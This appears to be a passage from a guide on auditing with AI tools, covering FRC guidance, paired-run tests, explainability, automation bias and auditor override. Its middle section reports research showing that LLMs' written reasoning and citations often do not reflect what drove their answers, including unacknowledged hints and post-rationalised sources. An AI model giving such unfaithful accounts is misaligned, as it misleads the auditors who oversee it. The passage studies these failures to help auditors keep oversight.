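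The guidance sets out three threats to independence besides self-review. A management threat arises if the auditor in effect helps to run the company. A self-interest threat may arise if the auditor appears to be showing off technology to win future work, especially technology that the company lacks. Regularly offering insights on matters unrelated to the audit may create a familiarity threat, because an informed outsider might think the auditor is too close to management. But firms don't need to document a formal assessment for every insight. Reporting a matter that auditing standards require them to report, such as a significant weakness in controls, poses no threat to independence.

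In both situations the guidance covers, something passes from the auditor to the client. The guidance doesn't settle what an auditor should do when a client's AI-drafted paper is entered into the audit tool, or when the auditor and the client have used the same model. For the paper, the auditor falls back on ISA 500's rules on information from the client.

The guidance does help when a client uses the tool's suggestions in the accounts that the tool later assesses. Suppose the auditor's tool finds in September that the wholesaler's loss rates look low and suggests higher ones, which the finance director adopts. If the same tool finds the rates reasonable at year-end, its result is worth little as evidence, because it is assessing its own suggestion. The firm should therefore record the insights it gives a client and check whether the client has used any of them in the accounts. Telling management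 only that the rates looked low, and leaving them to work out new ones, would reduce the problem.

### The paired-run test

To find out whether preparation context matters in a particular case, the auditor can run the tool with and without it and compare the answers. Everything else has to stay the same, including the data, prompt, settings and model version. Many LLMs give slightly different answers even to identical requests, so the auditor also needs to repeat one run unchanged.

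In an invented example, an auditor asks a tool to estimate the expected loss on 40 overdue customers of one company. Before starting, the auditor decides to count two estimates as different only if they are more than five percentage points apart. Two identical runs without last year's memo differ on 2 of the 40 estimates. When the auditor adds the memo, 9 estimates differ from the first run, and 7 of those move towards last year's estimate.

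| Comparison | Estimates that differ | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical runs | 2 | 5% |
| Without the memo and with it | 9 | 22.5% |

If the memo had no effect, adding it should have produced about 2 differences, as the repeat did. Adding the memo produced 9, so it probably caused about 7 of them, although the auditor can't tell from the counts which ones would have appeared anyway.

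One repeat gives only a rough measure of ordinary variation. A tool that usually differs on 4 of 40 estimates would still differ on 2 or fewer about 22% of the time. But if each estimate varies independently, it would differ on 9 or more by chance less than 2% of the time. The direction of the changes is weaker evidence. If each of the 9 were equally likely to move either way, at least 7 would move towards last year's answer about 9% of the time. Repeating both versions several times is easy and would make the result much more reliable.

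The test shows that the memo changed the output, but not whether it improved it. The auditor has to check the evidence on the nine customers to find that out.

| Effect of the memo | Customers | What this year's evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate moved towards last year's | 4 | The new estimate. The memo mentioned parent-company guarantees, which are still in force |
| Estimate moved towards last year's | 3 | The old estimate. The memo praised payment records that have since got worse |
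| Estimate moved away from last year's | 2 | Neither in particular. Further runs without the memo gave similar changes |

Leaving aside the last two customers, the memo corrected four estimates and spoiled three, so the tool was slightly more accurate with it. But the three spoiled estimates could together be material. If each lowers the allowance by £90,000, the total is £270,000, above a materiality of £250,000. The 31 unchanged estimates may also be wrong, because a tool can make the same mistake with or without a memo.

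The obvious remedy is to give the tool the guarantees themselves instead of the memo. It would then have the facts that improved four answers without the outdated opinion that made three worse.

The auditor can also test whether the tool is relying on last year's figure rather than the facts in the memo. In a test copy kept separate from the audit file, the auditor changes only last year's loss rate, for example from 40% to 20%. If the tool's estimates also fall, the tool is anchoring on a number that no evidence supports. The same test works for a client's position paper or retained memory, but not for instructions that the vendor won't let anyone switch off.

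### Why the auditor may want to keep the context

An auditor who stripped out all preparation context would lose a lot, including the four guarantees. A tool without a materiality threshold would report trivial differences, and a tool without instructions might compress every part of a long document equally, including the most important parts.

Auditing standards also call for auditors to use what they learned before. ISA 315, on identifying risks, requires an auditor who intends to use information from previous audits to evaluate whether it is still relevant and reliable. ISA 540 requires the auditor to review how earlier estimates turned out. These requirements suggest giving the tool a record of last year's judgement and its outcome instead of last year's memo. For example, "we accepted a 40% loss rate, and customers then failed to pay 55%" includes the outcome as well as the old opinion,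 which would steer the tool toward questioning the old rate instead of repeating it.

An auditor who knows that the tool read last year's memo can check whether the housebuilder is still "slow but reliable", and knows not to treat the tool's agreement with the memo as confirmation.

### What to record

The FRC's June 2025 publication on AI in audit includes guidance on documenting tools that use AI. The FRC describes this guidance as not prescriptive, so a firm can decide how to record preparation context. For a material estimate, a record like this invented example would let a reviewer see what shaped the answer and repeat the run.

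| Item | Entry for the housebuilder's debt |
|---|---|
| Tool, model and settings | Credit review tool 4.2, with the model's name, version and date; standard settings |
| Standing instructions | Prompt set 17, held centrally; the team made no changes |
| Thresholds | News search for customers owing over £600,000; lowered to £250,000 for this audit by the manager |
| Documents supplied | Ledger extract, bank statements, the housebuilder's email, last year's memo |
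| Memory | Switched off |
| Client's use of AI | Finance director used an LLM to draft the paper on loss rates; the auditor did not upload it. The client's vendor confirmed a different model |
| Effect of context | 80% without last year's memo, 60% with it; three runs of each |
| Decision | Senior rejected the memo's description of the customer because it has paid nothing since year-end; manager agreed |

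The tool should fill in as much of this as it can when it runs, because people are poor at reconstructing later what they looked at, and the vendor may have updated the model by then. The pilots, for example, "remembered" cues that had not been there. For a translation aid or a sample-size calculator, the first two lines are probably enough.

Some vendors won't disclose their standing instructions, and the record should then include that fact. The FRC doesn't treat an inaccessible component as a reason to reject a tool, but the lack of access may be a reason for the firm to test the tool more. An auditor who can't read the instructions can still enter a few customers whose debts are plainly bad and check whether the tool rates those customers as reliable.

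## Tracing how the tool reached its conclusion

A complete record of a tool's inputs doesn't show how the tool got from them to a conclusion such as "the allowance is reasonable". Most audit tools give some account of that step, such as a table of points, a chart of influential features, links to documents or a few paragraphs of reasoning. An auditor can check different things with each.

| Explanation | What the auditor can check | What may stay hidden |
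|---|---|---|
| Rule or score breakdown | Whether the tool read each feature correctly and added up the points | Why each feature earns the points it does |
| Feature attribution | Which features moved the score most | How the features work in combination |
| Citations to source passages | Whether each passage supports the statement | Whether the tool used the passage, and what else influenced it |
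| An LLM's written reasoning | Whether the argument is sound | Whether that argument produced the answer |

A faithful explanation describes what produced the tool's output. A score breakdown is faithful if the tool calculates the score that way. Attributions, citations and written reasoning can all be plausible without being faithful, because they can give a reason that could have produced the output but did not.

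### A score that adds up

In an invented example, a tool gives points to each journal entry at a London company and flags any entry that scores 60 or more. One December entry scores 70.

| What the tool read | Points |
|---|---|
| Posted at 23:40, outside office hours | 25 |
| Pairs two accounts that rarely go together | 20 |
| Round sum of £180,000 | 15 |
| Posted by hand | 10 |
| Total | 70 |

The auditor asks the clerk about the late-night entry and learns that she posted it at 15:40. The company's ledger runs on a server in Singapore, eight hours ahead, and the tool read the server's clock. Without those 25 points the entry scores 45, which is below the threshold.

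Before moving on from the entry, the auditor needs to correct the clock setting and rescore every entry. With the wrong setting, an entry posted in London at 01:00 appears in the ledger as 09:00 and gets no points for its timing. If it shares the other three features, it scores 45 instead of 70, and nobody looks at it.

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) works through a similar case at a hypothetical retailer. The tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time. The team finds that the values are correct, which suggests that the odd ones may be the journals with the same description that the tool did not flag. They then discover that the transactions are genuine but someone recorded the descriptions wrongly. They could find this error because the tool showed which features made the entries stand out.

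Some breakdowns include a judgement that isn't visible in the points. In the contract-review example from the FRC's 2026 guidance, the auditor can see which risk indicators each contract triggered. Some indicators depend only on whether a clause is present, such as a refund clause. Others depend on an LLM's evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time. That evaluation may be wrong even when the points are added correctly, so the auditor also needs the extract on which the LLM based it.

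### Dividing up a score that doesn't add up

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the score is not a simple sum of points. For example, a late posting may matter little by itself but a great deal when the amount is also a round sum. Feature attribution still divides the score among the features. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

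φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's score when the features in S keep their actual values and all the others take ordinary ones. The formula averages how much the score changes when feature i is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

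A hypothetical model uses two features, late posting and round sums. It scores an entry with neither feature at 10, one with only late posting at 30, one with only a round sum at 20, and one with both at 80.

late posting = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 20) = 40

round sum = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 30

The shares add up to 70, which is the gap between this entry's score and an ordinary one's. If the late posting is another clock error, an auditor who subtracts its share from the total gets 40, but the model gives a round sum posted in the daytime only 20. With a threshold of 30, the auditor would leave the entry flagged when the model would clear it. The only safe way to find the corrected score is to correct the time and run the model again.

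A model with 20 features has more than a million possible feature sets, so software usually estimates each feature's share. The shares also depend on what the software treats as ordinary. The FRC acknowledges that techniques like SHAP describe how inputs relate to outputs, not the model's true internal processing. It accepts approximate explanations, produced after the event, where they suit the tool's use. Such explanations are reasonable for choosing journals to test, because the auditor then examines the entries. A chart of feature shares would be much weaker support for an estimate that nobody checks against other evidence.

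### Citations the tool may not have used

When an LLM cites a source, the auditor can check whether the passage supports the statement, but not whether the LLM relied on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the tool also retrieved the document and the document influenced the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this from memory and then cite a document that agrees, producing the same output as if it had relied on the document. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57% of citations.

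Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with smaller models and a better control. A model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the four words were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still among the five passages.

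The original model moved its citation to the doctored passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on web pages. Three versions trained further to search for and give correct answers did no better, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. All four models are small by current standards, so their rates are weak evidence about the LLM in a large firm's tool. The rates also don't show progress since 2024, because the model and the method were different.

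An auditor who opened the passage about the television episode would see that it doesn't support the answer. But reading the source won't expose a citation that is correct but unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the model may have answered from memory and then added a source that happens to agree. Suppose a memo on the invented tile wholesaler says that the housebuilder's parent company is financially strong, and cites the parent's annual report. The auditor finds the sentence in the report and ticks it off. If the model was instead relying on two-year-old news coverage in its training data, that outdated information may also have influenced the rest of the memo, where there is no citation to check.

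### Whether written reasoning reports what drove the answer

The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that a tool's output may include the chain of thought that led to it, with references to the information considered. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning an LLM writes before its answer. The suggestion assumes that the written steps led to the answer, and researchers have tested that assumption in several ways.

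One method is to add a hint to a question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the wrong answer, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A different method of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, nearly double the earlier figure, but Young attributes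 the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

The model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 35.5% of the time when the hint was that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion, and 79.4% when it was a leaked answer key. In the preparation context, last year's memo and the finance director's paper resemble the first two hints more than the third. If the same pattern holds in audit tools, the written reasoning is least informative about the influences an auditor would most want to know about.

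It also matters which text the auditor sees. Many models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of working texts but only 28.6% of answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. If a firm buys a tool that shows only the final answer or a summary of the working text, its auditors may miss evidence of what influenced the answer.

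Because hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked 15 models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X, for 4,834 pairs. Some models repeatedly gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time. When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, one model answered no, reasoning from the hemispheres. When the places were reversed, it argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and again mostly answered no. The rate of such pairs ranged from almost zero to 13%, depending on the model. The researchers think the models lean towards yes or no and then justify that answer, but they acknowledge that the changed wording may cause the models to recall different facts. An auditor can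 use the same method by asking in separate sessions whether the allowance is adequate and whether it is too low. If the tool argues convincingly for yes both times, neither argument deserves much weight.

Other researchers test a model's reasoning by altering it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps to see whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, it changed for fewer than 18% of steps. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, but 24% on medical questions. Grok-4's reasoning mode did worse on one task than its ordinary mode, so a model sold as a "reasoning" model may still not depend on its steps.

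Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. For one small model, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the error. This suggests that written steps are least informative about how a model reached its answer when the task is easy for it, and that on harder tasks the steps, including any mistakes in them, have more effect on the answer.

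Written reasoning is still useful. If it includes the sentence "management is confident of recovery, so no further provision is needed", the auditor has something to challenge. But a chain of thought that never mentions last year's memo is poor evidence that the memo had no effect. The FRC offers its suggestion as a remedy for misinterpreting an output, and it is sensible for that purpose. An auditor who sees that the reasoning discusses only lease clauses is less likely to mistake the result for a summary of the whole contract. The auditor still has to check the reasoning like any other draft argument, rather than file it as a log of what the software did.

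### Removing a passage and running the tool again

A version of the paired-run test gives better evidence of what the tool relied on. The auditor removes the cited passage from a test copy, runs the tool again several times and checks whether the conclusion changes.

In an invented example, the tool finds a wholesaler's allowance adequate and cites a housebuilder's email promising to pay. The auditor runs three versions ten times each.

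| Version | Runs that find the allowance adequate |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 9 of 10 |
| Without the email, which the memo cites | 8 of 10 |
| Without last year's memo, which it doesn't cite | 3 of 10 |

Removing the email made hardly any difference, but removing last year's memo caused a large drop. If the memo had no effect, a drop that big would occur only about once in a hundred tries. The tool depended much more on the memo, which it never mentioned, than on the email it cited.

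The tool may have used the email even if its conclusion stays the same without it. The finance director's paper may quote the email, so the promise would still be in the folder. The model's training data may also have included information about the customer, which nobody can take out. If either of two documents is enough to support the conclusion, removing them one at a time will make both look irrelevant, so the auditor has to remove them together.

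A changed conclusion shows that the passage mattered, but not that it mattered for the stated reason. Deleting a page also shortens the input and moves everything after it, which can change the answer by itself. Khan and Bhuyan show why a test also needs a run on the unedited input. In one version of their test, models seemed to cite doctored passages 79% to 90% of the time. That figure would have looked like overwhelming evidence without the unedited run, in which the models had already cited every one of those passages.

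Like any paired run, the check also can't show whether the conclusion is right. A tool might rely entirely on the email, as stated in its explanation, but the housebuilder might still be unable to pay.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Explaining a tool's answers may not help people catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were favourable or to answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved people's results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

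Later research mostly supports this. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In one study, maps highlighting suspicious areas of a mammogram helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged them to over-diagnose when it was wrong. In others, very simple explanations made people especially vulnerable to bad advice, and complex ones overloaded them. They left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of this work, including Bansal's.

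Three more recent experiments deal with how much people rely on particular forms of explanation.

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions with 37.0% accuracy alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose with the explanation even though their accuracy did not. They also knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so many were rejecting good answers, and the explanations didn't cure that either.
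- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when an LLM explained its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.
- *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label without reasons, 66% of the tutors' answers were wrong, against 75.5% for the public. With written reasoning, there was no significant difference between the groups. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance.

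The experiments on auditors described earlier varied the source of the evidence or the tool's reputation, but none varied whether the tool gave an explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Auditing* (Zhang, Cho and Vasarhelyi, 2022) demonstrated how SHAP and similar methods could explain a model that assesses the risk of misstatement, but it did not test auditors' decisions. Romeo and Conti's review included 11 studies from healthcare and only three from finance. The case that explanations can mislead auditors therefore rests on studies of people in other kinds of work. The result for tutors makes that case harder to dismiss, because tutors are also professionals.

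Part of the reason may be that people mistake length and fluency for expertise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers without helping people tell the right ones from the wrong ones. An explanation also changes the question the auditor asks. An auditor who sees only the figure of £510,000 has to look at the debts to judge whether it is enough. If the tool adds three paragraphs of reasons, the auditor can instead judge whether the reasons make sense, without looking at any records.

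Explanations do help when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI's help. People were less likely to accept a wrong route when the maze was hard to solve alone but the explanation made the mistake easy to spot. Higher pay for correct answers also made them more careful. The researchers think people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

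Linking each statement in a tool's memo to its source can save an auditor a lot of time. Suppose a memo makes 30 factual statements, and finding the support for each takes ten minutes in an unsorted folder. Checking them all takes five hours, and few auditors on a tight budget would do it. If each statement links to the exact line of a contract or bank statement, so that checking it takes one minute, the job takes half an hour. A link to a 40-page contract saves little time because the auditor still has to find the relevant line.

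But citations direct the auditor to what is in the documents, and no passage states the most important fact about the housebuilder, which is that it has paid nothing since year-end. An auditor could follow all 30 links, find every statement correct and still miss it. It helps if the auditor writes down, before opening the memo, what they would expect to see if the debt were good, such as receipts in January and February, and then looks for those.

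### What the file must show

Auditors must document how they reached their conclusions, whether or not they used software. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires working papers that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures performed, their results, the evidence obtained, and the significant matters and judgements behind the conclusions. If the auditor found information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the working papers must show how the auditor dealt with it.

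The PCAOB's AS 1215 applies much the same test to audits under its rules. The outsider must be able to understand the work, its results and the conclusions, and see who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Under both standards, auditors may explain the file orally but can't use an oral explanation in place of missing documentation, so the file must record why the team trusted the tool, even if the partner remembers.

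Under both standards, the outsider must be able to follow the audit but need not be able to reconstruct a neural network. Much of the information about the software can be kept outside the engagement file. The FRC's 2025 guidance divides this information between the firm's central records and the engagement file.

| Firm's central records | Engagement file |
|---|---|
| What the tool does, and the model behind it | A brief description, and what the tool contributes to this audit |
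| When its use is appropriate | Why this team considered it appropriate |
| How the firm developed and tested it | Evidence of central approval, unless the firm approved it for every audit |
| Versions approved and retired | Version used, unless controls allow only the latest approved one |
| How the tool is explainable enough for its purpose | Data and prompts entered, any settings changed, and how the team knew the data were complete and accurate |
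| Training, including ways to mitigate automation bias | How the team used the output in its judgement or further work |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally, while a tool built for one client needs more documentation on that client's file. The FRC also warns against documenting too much, because it takes time away from more useful work. An audit team that uses an LLM to research a company and checks every output against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool.

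Two parts of the FRC's guidance could allow weak audit files. The first lets auditors judge whether to document each run of a tool or only the last. This is sensible for a routine search, but for a material estimate, documenting only the last run could hide that the auditor had worked backwards from the client's figure, so the firm should require the earlier runs to stay on file. Under the second, auditors may not need to document tools that don't perform audit procedures, which include tools that write first drafts of working papers, if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without that documentation. That works for a tool that tidies up notes, but when the draft contains the conclusion on bad debts, the reviewer needs to know that the software reached it before the auditor did.

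If the vendor of a bought-in tool keeps its workings closed, the FRC still expects the firm to record what the tool does, when to use it, how its use meets auditing and ethical standards, which versions the vendor supports and how updates will happen. The firm may rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. If the vendor updates it continuously without version numbers, the firm documents how it makes sure that the tool stays fit for purpose. The firm must also judge, from whatever it can obtain, whether the tool is explainable enough. (How far good test results can make up for closed workings is a matter for approval.)

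We can try the outsider's test on an invented file. One version of the wholesaler's working papers reads: "Credit review tool assessed the allowance as reasonable. Output reviewed, explanation consistent with our understanding, no exceptions." An experienced auditor who had never seen the client would learn that a tool and a person agreed, but not what they agreed on. Adding the model's name and a ten-page chain of thought would not help much.

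A better version of the file identifies the largest overdue debt and links to the bank statements, which show no receipts since year-end. It records that the tool relied on the housebuilder's email and proposed a 40% loss, while the senior expected 80%. It explains why the senior gave the email little weight, and records the £200,000 difference, what the team did about it, and who reviewed the decision. A manager can test the file by covering up the tool's memo and asking whether the remaining evidence and reasons support the conclusion.

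## Making sure the auditor can overrule the tool

If a manager sets aside a tool's memo and finds that the remaining evidence doesn't support it, the manager must be able to reject the memo. Most tools have a button for this, but the manager also needs the standing, time and knowledge to use it, and pressing it may change nothing in the audit.

### What an override needs

An auditor can overrule a tool only if five conditions hold. Each tends to leave a visible sign when it is missing.

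| Condition | What the auditor needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Freedom to reject the output without a penalty | Only people who disagree have to write a reason |
| Time | Enough minutes to read the source records | The log shows less time per item than it takes to open and read the source |
| Independent information | Evidence that the tool did not select or summarise | The reviewer opened only the tool's memo |
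| Competence | Enough skill to recognise a wrong answer | The auditor can't say what would have made them reject the output |
| Effect | A change in what the audit then does | The tool's figure is still in the final schedule |

In practice, auditors can lack the authority to overrule a tool even when the firm's manual grants it. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing* (2025), interviewed 14 people, mostly partners and managers at large audit firms. The firms generally did not make AI tools mandatory, but audit managers had to explain why they weren't using one. The firms treated these explanations as feedback for improving the tools, which is sensible. But the requirement also gives busy managers a reason to use the tool, because using it requires no explanation.

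The same imbalance can affect individual outputs, as with the planning form that required an explanation only for raising the risk rating. Removing that requirement would weaken the audit file, so it is better to ask for one sentence on any material item, whether the auditor accepts or changes the tool's output. For the invented tile wholesaler, an auditor would struggle to complete "I accept a 40% loss on the housebuilder's debt because" when the housebuilder has paid nothing since year-end.

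Auditors who lack competence can wrongly override good advice as well as wrongly accept bad advice. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors first wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills. The weakest often included data analysis and IT. The auditors then assessed a client's aggressive valuation assumption. A specialist always told them the assumption was aggressive, but the researchers varied how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills tended to discount this sound advice when the specialist had relied more on AI. In such cases, an override may reflect the auditor's discomfort with technology more than any fault in the advice.

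The auditor can test the last condition by changing the loss rate on the £500,000 debt from 40% to 80% in a test copy. The allowance should rise from £510,000 to £710,000, and the list of misstatements and the draft memo should change with it. The auditor should then refresh the data and check all three again, because some systems rerun their calculations and restore the original figure.

### 120 alerts in four hours

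A firm can check whether auditors have enough time to review a tool's alerts by comparing the time planned for each alert with the time a review takes. Suppose a tool raises 120 alerts on a company's payments, and the audit plan gives a senior four hours to review them, or two minutes each. If reading the invoice, contract and bank record behind an alert takes nine minutes, the senior can't read them for every alert in the time planned.

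time needed = 120 × 9 minutes = 1,080 minutes = 18 hours

In two minutes, the senior can judge whether the alert sounds plausible but can't check whether it is right. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, sees the same problem elsewhere, saying that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Four hours is enough to read the sources behind 26 alerts properly. The firm can therefore cut the number of alerts, rank them, or add people.

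| Choice | What happens in the four hours | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer alerts | The firm raises the threshold until 26 remain, and the senior reads them all | Nobody sees the other 94 |
| Risk-ranked review | The senior reads the 20 most serious and 6 picked at random from the other 100 | 94 remain unread, but the random picks give some information about them |
| More staff | Five auditors read 24 each | 14 more hours of work |

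Suppose five of the 100 lower-ranked alerts point to real errors. A random sample of six has only a 27% chance of including any of them, so finding none is weak evidence about the rest. If the firm does the same in ten similar reviews and pools the results, the chance of including at least one real error rises to about 96%. Ranking is therefore much more useful when someone at the firm collects the results than when each team files its own.

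Raising the threshold costs the least, and may be right if most alerts are trivial. But auditors then stop seeing the lower-ranked errors, so the firm loses the chance to learn that the threshold is too high. Adding staff is the safest choice for payments that could hide fraud, provided the extra people understand what they are reviewing. If direct links to the sources cut reading time to four minutes an alert, two people could review every alert in the time available.

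Whichever option the firm chooses, the audit file has to show which items the reviewer actually reviewed. Some software marks unread items as cleared when a reviewer closes the task, and the working papers would then show 120 reviews when there were 26.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Even an auditor with enough time may not think independently. "Cognitive forcing" designs make people think at the moment of decision, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

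The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or decide first and then see it, with the chance to revise their answer. Another group had no AI.

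| Result for the ingredient | No AI | AI's answer at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance when people chose the ingredient, and did not differ significantly in how well they worked. But they did not make people more accurate overall, and when the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice still did much better. For the full answer, which included the replacement, the rate of following wrong advice fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

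The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people were about 72% accurate with immediate advice and 67% with forced thinking. Forced thinking therefore raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points on the meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the other three-quarters, which nearly cancels out. The loss is uncertain, because the overall scores did not differ significantly. If the same effects held for a tool that is right 95% of the time, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. It would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did roughly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is much more plausible for a material bad-debt estimate than for 400 matched delivery notes.

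People also did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. A firm that chooses between two designs by asking staff which they prefer may well pick the one that lets more errors through.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, it cut the rate of following a wrong ingredient suggestion from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Auditors might be more like the first group, but nobody in the experiment was an auditor, and the top performer in each batch won only $3.

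In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task, which removes one common objection. But when these radiologists disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, so recording a view first can also make a person defend it. When an auditor's recorded view and the tool's output are far apart, a colleague should therefore look at the evidence too.

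### Evidence without an answer, or on both sides

A tool can also leave out the recommendation. For the wholesaler, it would list the housebuilder's missing payments, the email and the trade press reports, but propose no loss rate. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested a version of this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), again with decisions about food. People made better decisions whether they saw the AI's explanation alone or with a recommendation, but only those who saw the explanation alone, and had to reach the conclusion themselves, learned something about nutrition.

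Drawing their own conclusion from the tool's list of evidence takes the auditor effort, and the tool's selection can still influence that conclusion. If the tool leaves out the lender's letter, the auditor will reach the wrong conclusion and may be more confident in it because they worked it out themselves.

Showing counter-evidence helps with this. The tool takes a hypothesis, such as "the housebuilder will pay", and sets out the evidence for and against it. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Thao Le and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary recommendation and found that it made people more accurate and less reliant on the AI, but slightly increased under-reliance. In a study of fact-checking by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023), people over-relied on an LLM's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they did no better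 than people who read search results instead.

Presenting arguments on both sides can also make weak evidence look balanced. An LLM told to argue that the housebuilder will pay will produce an argument even if the evidence for it is weak, and an auditor in a hurry may settle on a position halfway between the two sides. Asking the tool for specific records that conflict with the client's figure, and letting it report that it found none, is safer.

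The simplest design is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its mistakes less than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also gave some protection. But in the third experiment, people with the AI made more errors than people without it, even after a warning. A firm should put the error rate on the screen instead of the accuracy rate, because this is easy to do, but it shouldn't count the warning as a review.

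### Where an agentic system should stop

With an agentic system, the auditor has to overrule a process while it runs. Under the FRC's 2026 guidance, a control point may come when an intermediate result is ready, when the system is about to take a certain action, or after a set amount of time or activity.

Stopping the tool early wastes less work. In an invented example, a system takes three hours to test the wholesaler's allowance and draft a memo. In the first ten minutes it selects the customers to investigate and leaves out the housebuilder. An auditor who stops it there loses ten minutes of work. One who finds the omission at the end would have to throw away three hours of work and a finished memo, and will be tempted to add a paragraph about the housebuilder instead.

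A useful control point shows the options the system rejected as well as what it did. For the wholesaler, that means listing the customers the system did not select, with the amount each one owes. The auditor also needs to be able to send the system back to an earlier step. If nobody responds, the system should wait. If it continues automatically after 60 seconds, the work goes ahead without the auditor's authorisation unless the auditor stops it in time.

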